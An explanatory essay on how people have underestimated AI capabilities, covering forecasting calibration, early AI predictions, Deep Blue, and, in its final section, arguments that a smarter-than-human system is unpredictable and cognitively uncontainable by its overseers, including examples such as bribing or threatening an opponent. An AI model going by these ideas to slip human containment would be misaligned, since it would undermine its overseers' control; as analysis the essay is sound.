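# Underestimating AI capabilities: the record of surprises, its causes, and what it means for forecasting and oversight

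## What it means to underestimate an AI system

Underestimating an AI system means expecting it to do less than it can, or expecting an ability to arrive later than it does. In 2022, 169 forecasters considered when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's strongest high-school mathematicians. The skilled generalists among them put the chance of gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and the subject specialists put it at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for an unofficial gold medal, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

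That may be an underestimate, but one result cannot show whether the forecasters misjudged AI or were unlucky. Events given a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in every forty-three cases. It also matters what exactly the forecasters got wrong.

### Ability, timing and effect

People can underestimate what an existing system can do, how soon a future system will reach some level of capability, or how much AI will affect the world. Someone can be wrong about one of these without being wrong about the others, because each depends on different facts.

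An existing system's capability is what it can achieve under the best known conditions, which may be much more than it showed in any one test. The Olympiad forecasters made a mistake about timing. They could have judged every system of 2022 perfectly and still missed the date, because it depended on how fast researchers would improve those systems. A system's effect in the world depends on its capability, but also on price, law, habit and whether people trust it enough to use it, so a model that could pass every medical examination might still never treat a patient.

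A group of people can make one of these errors without making the others, as a survey of forecasts for 2025 showed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 respondents, most of whom were early in their careers and expected very fast progress. The survey covered five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The median forecast was close on most of them. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But the same people expected three leading AI companies to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, which was about three times the actual share.

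Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that in the 18 months to October 2026, most forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue were too low, but most forecasters had rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

People can underestimate what AI systems can do now and still make forecasts that are too high. The 2025 survey included SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Some respondents underestimated the state of the art, reasoning from a best score of 55% when a newer model had already reached 71.7%. Yet the median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, higher than the actual score of 80.9%.

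The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also warns that benchmarks are imperfect measures of the abilities people care about. It gives the example of ImageNet, an image recognition test whose "human performance" score is based on one graduate student's labels. A surprise about when AI passed human level may therefore depend partly on which person was used for the comparison.

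### What a forecast has to contain

The generalists in the 2022 tournament were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The specialists were domain experts chosen for their knowledge of a subject such as AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds no empirical basis for giving either kind of expertise more weight on the long-run future of AI.

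Scoring either group fairly requires each forecaster to give a probability distribution over the possible results, rather than a single number. Suppose someone predicts the best score on a benchmark at the end of next year, and puts a 10% chance on a result below 30 points, 50% on a result below 45 and 90% on a result below 70. The median is 45, because the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to be above or below it. If the best score turns out to be 70, the outcome percentile is 90, because the forecaster put a 90% chance on a lower result.

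Let *F*(*x*) be the probability the forecaster gave to a result of *x* or less. If the actual result is *x*, the outcome percentile is 100 × *F*(*x*). For dates, a lower number means faster progress, so the scale is reversed to make a high percentile always mean more progress than expected. On that scale, the Olympiad medal was above the 97th percentile for the superforecasters and above the 91st for the domain experts.

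Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80% to each of a hundred events, about eighty of them occur. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra publicly named five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were well calibrated, AI would manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. By 13 August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had done or probably done three of the easier five, including the hardest problem of that year's Olympiad. It had not clearly done any of the harder five, though the one about publishable mathematics was arguable. Ten tasks are far too few to measure anyone's calibration, but the tally was already close to what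 the percentages implied for December, and Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. A weather forecaster who issues the same broad forecast every day, based on the long-run record, can be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Forecasters who are well calibrated on precise, short-term questions, such as whether a model will score above 90% on a particular test by next year, may not be well calibrated on vague, long-term ones, such as when AI will match human intelligence in general.

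### Telling bias from bad luck

If a forecaster's distributions are right, the percentiles at which outcomes land should be spread evenly, with a tenth of all results in the bottom tenth of their distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe what departures from evenness usually mean. Percentiles that cluster towards one end point to bias, and for someone who habitually underestimates AI they will cluster near the top. Clusters at both ends suggest ranges that are too narrow, which is overconfidence without a lean in either direction, and a cluster in the middle suggests ranges that are too wide.

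A simple version of the test uses only the medians. For an unbiased forecaster, each result has an even chance of landing above the median, so ten independent results can fall above or below in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. One of these puts all ten above, and ten put nine above and one below. The chance of nine or more above the median without any bias is therefore 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. If nine or more below would equally have counted as evidence of overestimation, the chance doubles to about 2%, which still makes bad luck a poor explanation.

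A single result such as the Olympiad medal cannot show that either group generally gives probabilities that are too low. It does favour the domain experts' forecast over the superforecasters', by a factor of nearly four (8.6/2.3).

Evenly spread percentiles are also weaker evidence of good forecasting than they seem. Gneiting and colleagues describe an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a chief forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One student always forecasts too high, another too low by the same amount, and the third makes the forecast's range too wide. The percentiles come out almost perfectly even, even though every forecast is faulty.

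Something similar happened with real forecasts of AI. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, and by June 2023 it could score 69 of them. Taken together, the percentiles gave no evidence of bias, but only because errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. A claim that people underestimate "AI progress" therefore needs to specify which kind of progress it means.

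### Ten benchmarks and one advance

The figure of 11 in 1,024 holds only if the ten results are independent, and benchmark results rarely are. Suppose all ten scores depend on a single advance, such as a training method that improves models at everything. All ten results will then land above the forecasters' medians if the method works better than expected, and below them if it works worse, so the ten results amount to a single coin toss. Even with unbiased forecasts, nine or more results would land above the median half the time.

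In a more realistic middle case, each result departs from its forecast by the sum of two independent random parts, one that all ten results share (the pace of the field that year) and one specific to the benchmark. If both parts have the same bell-shaped distribution around zero, the departures have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they move together exactly. A result lands above its median when its own part is greater than the negative of the shared part. That negative has the same distribution as the ten benchmark-specific parts, so it is equally likely to hold any of the eleven ranks among them. Every count of results above their medians, from zero to ten, therefore has a chance of 1 in 11. The chance of nine or more is 2 in 11, or about 18%, compared with 1% if the results were independent.

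Researchers who study pupils in classes or patients in clinics have the same problem and correct for it with the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula as 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of members in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent ones. Ten results with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 10/5.5, or fewer than two, independent results.

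Scores on different AI benchmarks are strongly correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a set. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 language models on ten benchmarks, with one factor explaining 75% of the variation. By the formula, ten benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent tests.

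That number probably overstates the problem. Zhu measured how scores correlate across models, but the test for bias depends on how forecast errors correlate. Scores correlate partly because newer models are better at everything, which forecasters already expect. Release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's general factor, so errors could well be less correlated than scores. But even at a correlation of 0.2, ten benchmarks amount to fewer than four independent tests. Adding forecasters does not help much either, because 421 people predicting the same year all face the same surprise. Better evidence would come from different years and from abilities that do not all depend on the same advance.

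### Which surprises people count

The arithmetic also assumes that someone fixed the list of questions before the results came in. Claims about AI surprises often start from the surprises instead. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, write that "capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect". Testing that claim requires counting all the predictions experts made, including the accurate ones and those that expected too much progress. A list of capability surprises (results far outside what informed people had predicted) can't show how often experts underestimate AI, however long it is, because it leaves out those other predictions.

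Memory may make this worse. *A predictive account of how novelty influences declarative memory* reviews experiments in which people remembered facts and stories better when these had violated their expectations. But in the experiment behind *Accurate Predictions Facilitate Robust Memory Encoding Independently From Stimulus Probability*, people remembered better what they had correctly predicted, and large prediction errors did not improve memory. The case for a selection effect doesn't depend on these findings, because the public record is lopsided anyway. When an ability arrives early, there is a date to record and usually a press release, but few people notice when one fails to arrive on time unless the person who promised it was famous.

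The choice of questions is another source of distortion. Benchmark builders want tasks that current systems fail, since a test that every model passes cannot rank them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes benchmarks whose writers inspect a model's output and write examples aimed at its weaknesses. Scores on such tasks start low and have a lot of room to rise. A forecaster who knows how the questions were chosen can allow for that, and the percentiles should then still spread evenly. But a run of underestimates on tasks that looked hard at the time is evidence about tasks of that sort, and may not apply to AI in general.

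Cotra also concedes having chosen milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. In August 2026, AI was well ahead of the forecast in mathematics but still far from being able to organise a wedding for a hundred guests, one of the messier tasks on the list. Scoring the forecasts early also skews the results, because a task that AI completes by August counts as done immediately, while a task still undone can't count as a failure until December.

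Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by writing the questions down in advance and scoring every one when it falls due. The 2022 tournament did this, so its Olympiad forecast is stronger evidence than a remembered anecdote. Its questions also extended well beyond AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both groups of forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology cannot explain their low forecasts for AI.

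## 1957 to 1997: overconfident researchers, confident sceptics and chess

In the best-known forecasts from the first decades of AI, leading researchers greatly overestimated progress, whereas the Olympiad forecasts of 2022 were too low. Some of the people who doubted those early researchers went on to expect too little. Chess shows both errors, because both sides made predictions about it that a match in 1997 tested.

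### Ten years to a chess champion

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made four predictions in a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the printed version, credits his close collaborator Allen Newell as joint author. The most famous prediction was that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules kept it out. Simon also predicted that, in the same ten years, a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics found beautiful, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

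Two years before the deadline, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared these predictions with existing programs in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He found that no program could play even amateur chess. The program that Newell and Simon had written with J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960.

The prediction about a theorem was no closer to coming true. A reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof about isosceles triangles that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who wrote around 300 AD. Herbert Gelernter, the program's author, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine did. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, nearly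 forty years after the speech. The predictions about music and psychology are harder to judge because the result depends on which critics and theories one counts.

Dreyfus thought these failures shared a pattern in which a dramatic early success raised expectations and then unexpected difficulties stopped progress. The clearest explanation came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes on machine translation. He observed that researchers had solved many problems in their first years and so believed that a working system was close, but those had been the easiest problems, and the few that remained were very hard.

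Simon's other famous prediction was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for Open Philanthropy, found it in a 1960 work. That makes the deadline 1980 rather than 1985, and the prediction failed by either date.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. But people could keep a comparative advantage in jobs that machines were also able to do, just as a lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still gain by hiring one to free up time for legal work. Simon wrongly said that machines would be technologically able to do all of these jobs.

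Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 only that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his prediction should have come true between 1992 and 1997, when the most celebrated AI system could only play chess.

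The most extravagant quotation from the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the Moon for months at a time, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

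### What their colleagues expected

Many people who knew computers well did not share this optimism. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, tried to persuade John Pierce, research director of Bell Labs, that machines would soon do much more. Pierce answered that he was not at all converted, and asked whether he would live to see Minsky win his bets.

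Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took a similar view, telling the same panel that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. This describes the neural networks that now do both tasks fairly well, although they run on ordinary digital hardware. But in 1963 he also warned that predictions about technology are usually too conservative, because people extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially.

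According to Muehlhauser, the earliest known survey of experts, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later. The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022, well after the dates Simon had named.

By then the failures had made the field more cautious. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the next few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow task. At a 1984 panel, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that expectations were again too high and that disappointment could lead to an "AI winter".

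In 1996 McDermott made the opposite mistake, telling his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best human chess players. He admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) that he and many others had been wrong.

### Dreyfus and Hofstadter on chess

Dreyfus had been mostly right about the programs of the 1960s and, in Muehlhauser's judgement, for roughly the right reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares his critique with the forecasts from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field. The Dartmouth forecasters had the most relevant expertise, so their predictions should have been more reliable, but Dreyfus's turned out better.

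Dreyfus's theory was less successful than his description. He argued that people rely on forms of thought that digital computers cannot reproduce. One was fringe consciousness, the background awareness that lets a chess player notice the important part of the board without checking every piece. If strong chess depended on this awareness, faster searching would never produce a champion.

It is less clear whether Dreyfus ever said outright that computers would never play chess well. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that in his 1992 book he dismissed formidable chess computers as something that would always be science fiction. But his 1965 claim that no program could play amateur chess was about the programs of the time, and it was true.

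The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a more precise guess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that some programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would "not be exclusively chess programs". They would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because they were bored and wanted to talk about poetry. The guess was about what chess requires and had no deadline, so only a program that could beat everyone at chess without general intelligence could refute it.

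### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match. Like most chess programs before it, Deep Blue combined a search through possible moves with a formula for judging the resulting positions.

The search considers each legal move, each reply to it, each answer to that reply, and so on to some depth. It can't continue to the end of the game, so it scores each position where it stops, using a formula called the evaluation function. This adds up features such as the pieces each side has left, the safety of the kings and the arrangement of the pawns. In 1997 Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 8,000 features. The program then works backwards from the scores. On the opponent's turns, it assumes the reply that leaves Deep Blue with the lowest score, and on Deep Blue's turns, it takes the move with the highest. The result is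 the move with the best guaranteed score within the depth searched.

The number of chess positions to examine grows very quickly with depth. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking *d* moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining about 35^*d* positions. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in the three minutes it had for an average move. That is enough to look only about seven moves ahead (35⁷ ≈ 64 billion).

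Alpha-beta pruning lets a chess program search deeper. Once the program has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can ignore the other replies to that move. In the best case, this reduces the number of positions to the square root of the full count, so each extra move of depth multiplies the work by about 6 (√35) instead of 35. A search of the same 36 billion positions then reaches a depth of nearly 14 moves. Deep Blue's pruning fell short of the best case, but the program also followed forcing lines, such as a series of checks and captures, well beyond its normal depth.

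This is why hardware mattered so much. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the 480 custom-built chips that did most of the computing. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed them, originally wanted to see what would happen if an earlier chess machine ran about a thousand times faster. With perfect pruning, a thousandfold increase in speed adds about four moves of depth (6⁴ ≈ 1,300).

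Deep Blue had none of the other abilities that Hofstadter thought would have to come with such play. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or even what checkmate was. Davis was writing after an earlier match in 1996, which Kasparov had won, and thought that Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had stepped back from the game, thought about his opponent, and found and exploited its weaknesses. A year later, Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. The result showed that a machine can play chess at that level without general intelligence, even though people may well need it.

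Knowing how Deep Blue worked did not make its moves easy to predict. In 1996 it played a pawn sacrifice against Kasparov that he had thought no computer would make.

Hofstadter was at first unimpressed by Deep Blue because he thought it revealed nothing about how people understand a chessboard. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asks in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. By June 2023 he had changed his mind about where AI was heading. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he recalls thinking that machines would need hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. He lists the events that overturned his beliefs, starting with Deep Blue's victory and continuing with programs for Go, translation and writing poetry. He now thought AI might soon eclipse humanity, perhaps in five years or in twenty,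 and the prospect terrified him.

The later view does not make the 1979 guess right, because programs that could talk about poetry arrived more than twenty years after the program that could beat the world chess champion.

### Moravec's paradox

McDermott remarked that Deep Blue could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec had made the general claim, now known as Moravec's paradox, that tasks adults find difficult, such as chess and algebra, are comparatively easy for machines, while things any small child can do, such as recognising a face or picking up a toy, are very hard.

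Moravec explained this by evolution: natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, but very little time to refine abstract reasoning. The older skills are therefore highly developed. People use them without conscious effort, so they don't notice how complicated these skills are.

The mathematician I. J. Good had made a similar argument in 1962. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, and its ancestors were human for only about a million of them. Good concluded that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably match a baby, though at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for only a little more. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. By 1970 he was predicting a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. Good had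 a plausible idea of which part was hard, but he could not work out from it how long that part would take.

The paradox helps explain why early results misled people. According to This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell*, the first reasoning programs did well enough to confirm the ancient belief that reasoning was the highest form of human intelligence. Someone who believed that would naturally conclude that the hardest part was nearly done. But the paradox cannot explain why chess, supposedly one of the tasks that are easy for machines, took nearly forty years.

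By 2026 the paradox holds up only in part. Machines are good at recognising faces and speech, which should have been among the hardest tasks. But robots are still far behind people at physical work in unfamiliar places, while AI systems can prove new theorems. The paradox also does not explain why, in Ajeya Cotra's tally of August 2026, AI was ahead of schedule in mathematics but nowhere near able to organise a wedding, since planning one is messy but most of it is correspondence and scheduling.

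A likely reason is that Moravec was writing when people programmed most abilities by hand, and it is hard to write down the steps of a skill that nobody can describe. A system that learns from examples can do without a description, but it needs a great many examples, and there is far more text to learn from than there are recordings of people doing manual work.

### Calling it mere calculation

After Deep Blue won, many commentators argued that it had not really been thinking. The Washington Examiner wrote that computers "do not think. They simply calculate". Time's *How Hard Is Chess* compared chess with arithmetic, which people need their minds to do. When a calculator does arithmetic, people conclude that arithmetic can be done without a mind, not that the calculator has one. People in AI use the term "AI effect" for this habit of no longer counting a task as intelligent once a machine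 can do it.

Before 1997, someone might have believed both that winning at chess takes a mind and that computers don't have minds. After Deep Blue won, they had to give up at least one of these beliefs, and it was reasonable to give up the belief that chess takes a mind. Some early researchers had thought that understanding great chess meant understanding the core of human thought, and Deep Blue's win was good evidence that they were wrong.

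McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, but rejected the usual reason, that it was only calculating. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as a single neuron is not. Those steps will look like blind calculation in any machine, however capable, so calculating cannot show that a machine isn't intelligent. McDermott's own reason was that Deep Blue was too narrow and could not even discuss the game it had just won. That objection has much less force in 2026, when a single model can discuss chess, write software and prove theorems.

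The AI effect helps to explain why people can watch machines succeed repeatedly without expecting more from the next one. Someone who decides that chess never needed a mind should also be less sure that translation or mathematics does, but it is easy to draw the first conclusion without the second. The AI effect cannot explain the errors in dated forecasts, such as that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, because whether they came true did not depend on what anyone meant by intelligence.

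### Is AI always twenty years away?

The famous predictions come from a handful of people. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to study the wider record. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from the literature for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range.

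The predicted dates varied enormously, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. The study tested two popular theories about the predictions. The data did not support the first, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The data gave some support to the second, that forecasters always place AI 15 to 25 years away, close enough to make the work seem important but too distant for anyone to be proved wrong soon. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

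That conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was made. In that column, "expert authority" meant relying on an expert's intuition, so an AI researcher who used a model counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Good and Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

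Armstrong then grouped the forecasters by occupation. Predictions of 10 to 25 years made up 54% of those from people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 47% from futurists, 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from everyone else. The data were sparse, but that range remained popular after the correction in every group except the last. The corrected data no longer supported the claim that experts and non-experts think alike.

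AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions. The six made before 1980 all gave times shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times. This supports the view that the founders were unusually optimistic. However, the six predictions were hardly independent, since Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view. Predictions from before and after 2000 were otherwise similar.

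The sample is also lopsided. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a public prediction may also have more exciting views than their colleagues. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than the public statements did.

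A more basic problem is that the study could only identify predictions that were too early. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so all 15 predictions whose dates had passed were wrong in that direction, and no prediction could yet be shown to be too late. A prediction of "twenty years" made in 1960 had been wrong since 1980, but one made in 2010 could not be proved too early before 2030.

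## 1965 to 2015: why a smarter system would do things its overseers had not thought of

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would play to win, but they could not predict its moves. Between the 1960s and 2015, a few writers argued more generally that a system much smarter than its overseers will do things they had not thought of. Unlike Simon's and Minsky's predictions, this argument doesn't depend on when such a system will exist.

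### Good and Vinge

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had already argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) against the popular view that machines can produce only what people have put into them. He pointed to checkers (draughts) programs that adjusted their play by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, such a program could beat the person who had written it, often with unforeseen tactics.

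In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, found the same idea, without the name, in Good's work from 1959.

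Good's argument was about how far machines could get ahead of people. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge came through his fiction to the question of whether people could foresee what such machines would do. He had wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, to which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed heavily, quotes Vinge's account of the rejection.

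Yudkowsky's version of the lesson, given in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. The word "significantly" matters because authors have some advantages over their characters. A novelist can spend a month on a remark a detective makes in a second, and can invent the crime after inventing the solution. But neither advantage helps with an idea the novelist would never have had.

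Vinge thought anyone trying to describe the future faced the same difficulty. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to minds they could not imagine. According to a collection of predictions at Elon University, he went further two years later, telling *Wired* that things beyond that point were "completely unknowable".

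That is a much stronger claim than Campbell's, because a writer who cannot say what a genius would think may still know that the genius will solve the problem. Yudkowsky accepted Campbell's claim but rejected the stronger one.

### The argument in four steps

Yudkowsky named the weaker claim Vinge's Principle. In the version given by Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Three premises lead to this conclusion:

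1. If you could name every move that a better player would make, you could make the same moves yourself.
2. Anyone who makes the same moves plays equally well.
3. You do not play as well as the better player.
4. Therefore, you cannot name every move that the better player would make.

The argument is valid, but its first premise should apply only to people who have no more time than the player and no machine to help them. A reader of the Arbital article objects that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 36 billion positions for an average move, and a person working without sleep at one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to examine as many.

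The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because someone who cannot predict *every* move may still predict nearly all of them. Many chess moves, such as recapturing a piece, are obvious enough that a strong amateur will foresee them whoever is playing. If an amateur has a 95% chance of predicting each of a champion's moves, independently of the others, they will predict all forty of the champion's moves in a game only about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰), and the few they miss may decide the game.

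### Surer of the result than of the moves

Being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions while being able to predict that it will reach its goal is known as Vingean uncertainty. Chess ratings make it easy to measure. In the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a gap of 400 points, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. For a gap of 800, it is 0.99. The weaker player can work this out before the game starts and still have no idea what the opponent will do on move twelve. As the gap grows, the result becomes more certain while the stronger player's choices become harder to guess.

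In *Belief in Intelligence*, reproduced on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov plays better chess than some lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, so he would guess the same move for either player in any given position. His belief still has content, because it leads him to expect that the game will end in a winning position for Kasparov.

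This is different from ordinary ignorance, as Arbital shows with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose you write down a probability for each of Deep Blue's possible moves on every turn. At the start of a game White has 20 legal moves, so if you know nothing about chess, you might give each one 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play terribly.

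An unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder that improves your chances. The same move by Deep Blue probably worsens them, because Deep Blue chooses the move that scores highest in its search, and a move you did not expect suggests that the search found something you missed. Kasparov had reason to worry about the pawn sacrifice of 1996 because he had thought that no computer would play it.

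This reasoning depends on knowing that the system is good at the task. Without a record of results like the one behind an Elo rating, an observer can't tell whether a strange move is brilliant or a mistake.

### Options that nobody listed

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can list all the legal moves in a position. When a weaker player fails to predict a move, it is usually because they couldn't tell it was the best one or see the plan that made it best. In most other activities, people cannot list all the options.

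Yudkowsky (2015) introduced the term "cognitively uncontainable" in *Cognitive uncontainability*. An agent is uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do there. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board, because the novice cannot imagine all the plans it might follow. The program is still containable in the wider world, since the novice can be sure it won't reach out and knock the board over.

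An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than people, because it may look in places that people find hard to search. Yudkowsky thought most anecdotes about surprising algorithms were of this kind, including those about evolved programs that found solutions their designers had not intended. AlphaGo's move 37, which startled professional Go players in 2016, is closer to the classic case, in which the agent is the better player.

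Whether people should expect such surprises depends on the domain. *Rich domain*, a short reference article, defines a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. First, its possible strategies are too numerous and too irregular for people to search for all the best ones. Second, its known rules don't let people easily prove that some event is impossible or some goal unreachable.

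Noughts and crosses meets neither condition. Players can fill its nine squares in at most 362,880 orders (9!), and symmetry makes most of these equivalent. A person who knows the basic strategy can always force a draw, so even a perfect player cannot beat them. Chess has far too many lines of play to search, but a person can still prove some things from its rules, such as that a king and bishop can never checkmate a lone king.

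*Rich domain* ranks real-world noughts and crosses as richer than the formal games of chess and Go, because a real opponent is a person. A player could distract, bribe or threaten that person as well as choose among the nine squares.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that a problem is rich only if more searching keeps producing better answers. A long random password has an enormous number of possible values, but every wrong guess is equally useless and gives no hint about the right one. Intelligence helps little there, unless the agent can find some other way to get the password.

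Deciding how much of the real world is rich takes judgement. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* proposes assuming at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable, unless its options are as narrow as those of a machine that only checks proofs. That figure is a proposal about how cautious to be rather than a measurement.

### Twenty options out of a thousand

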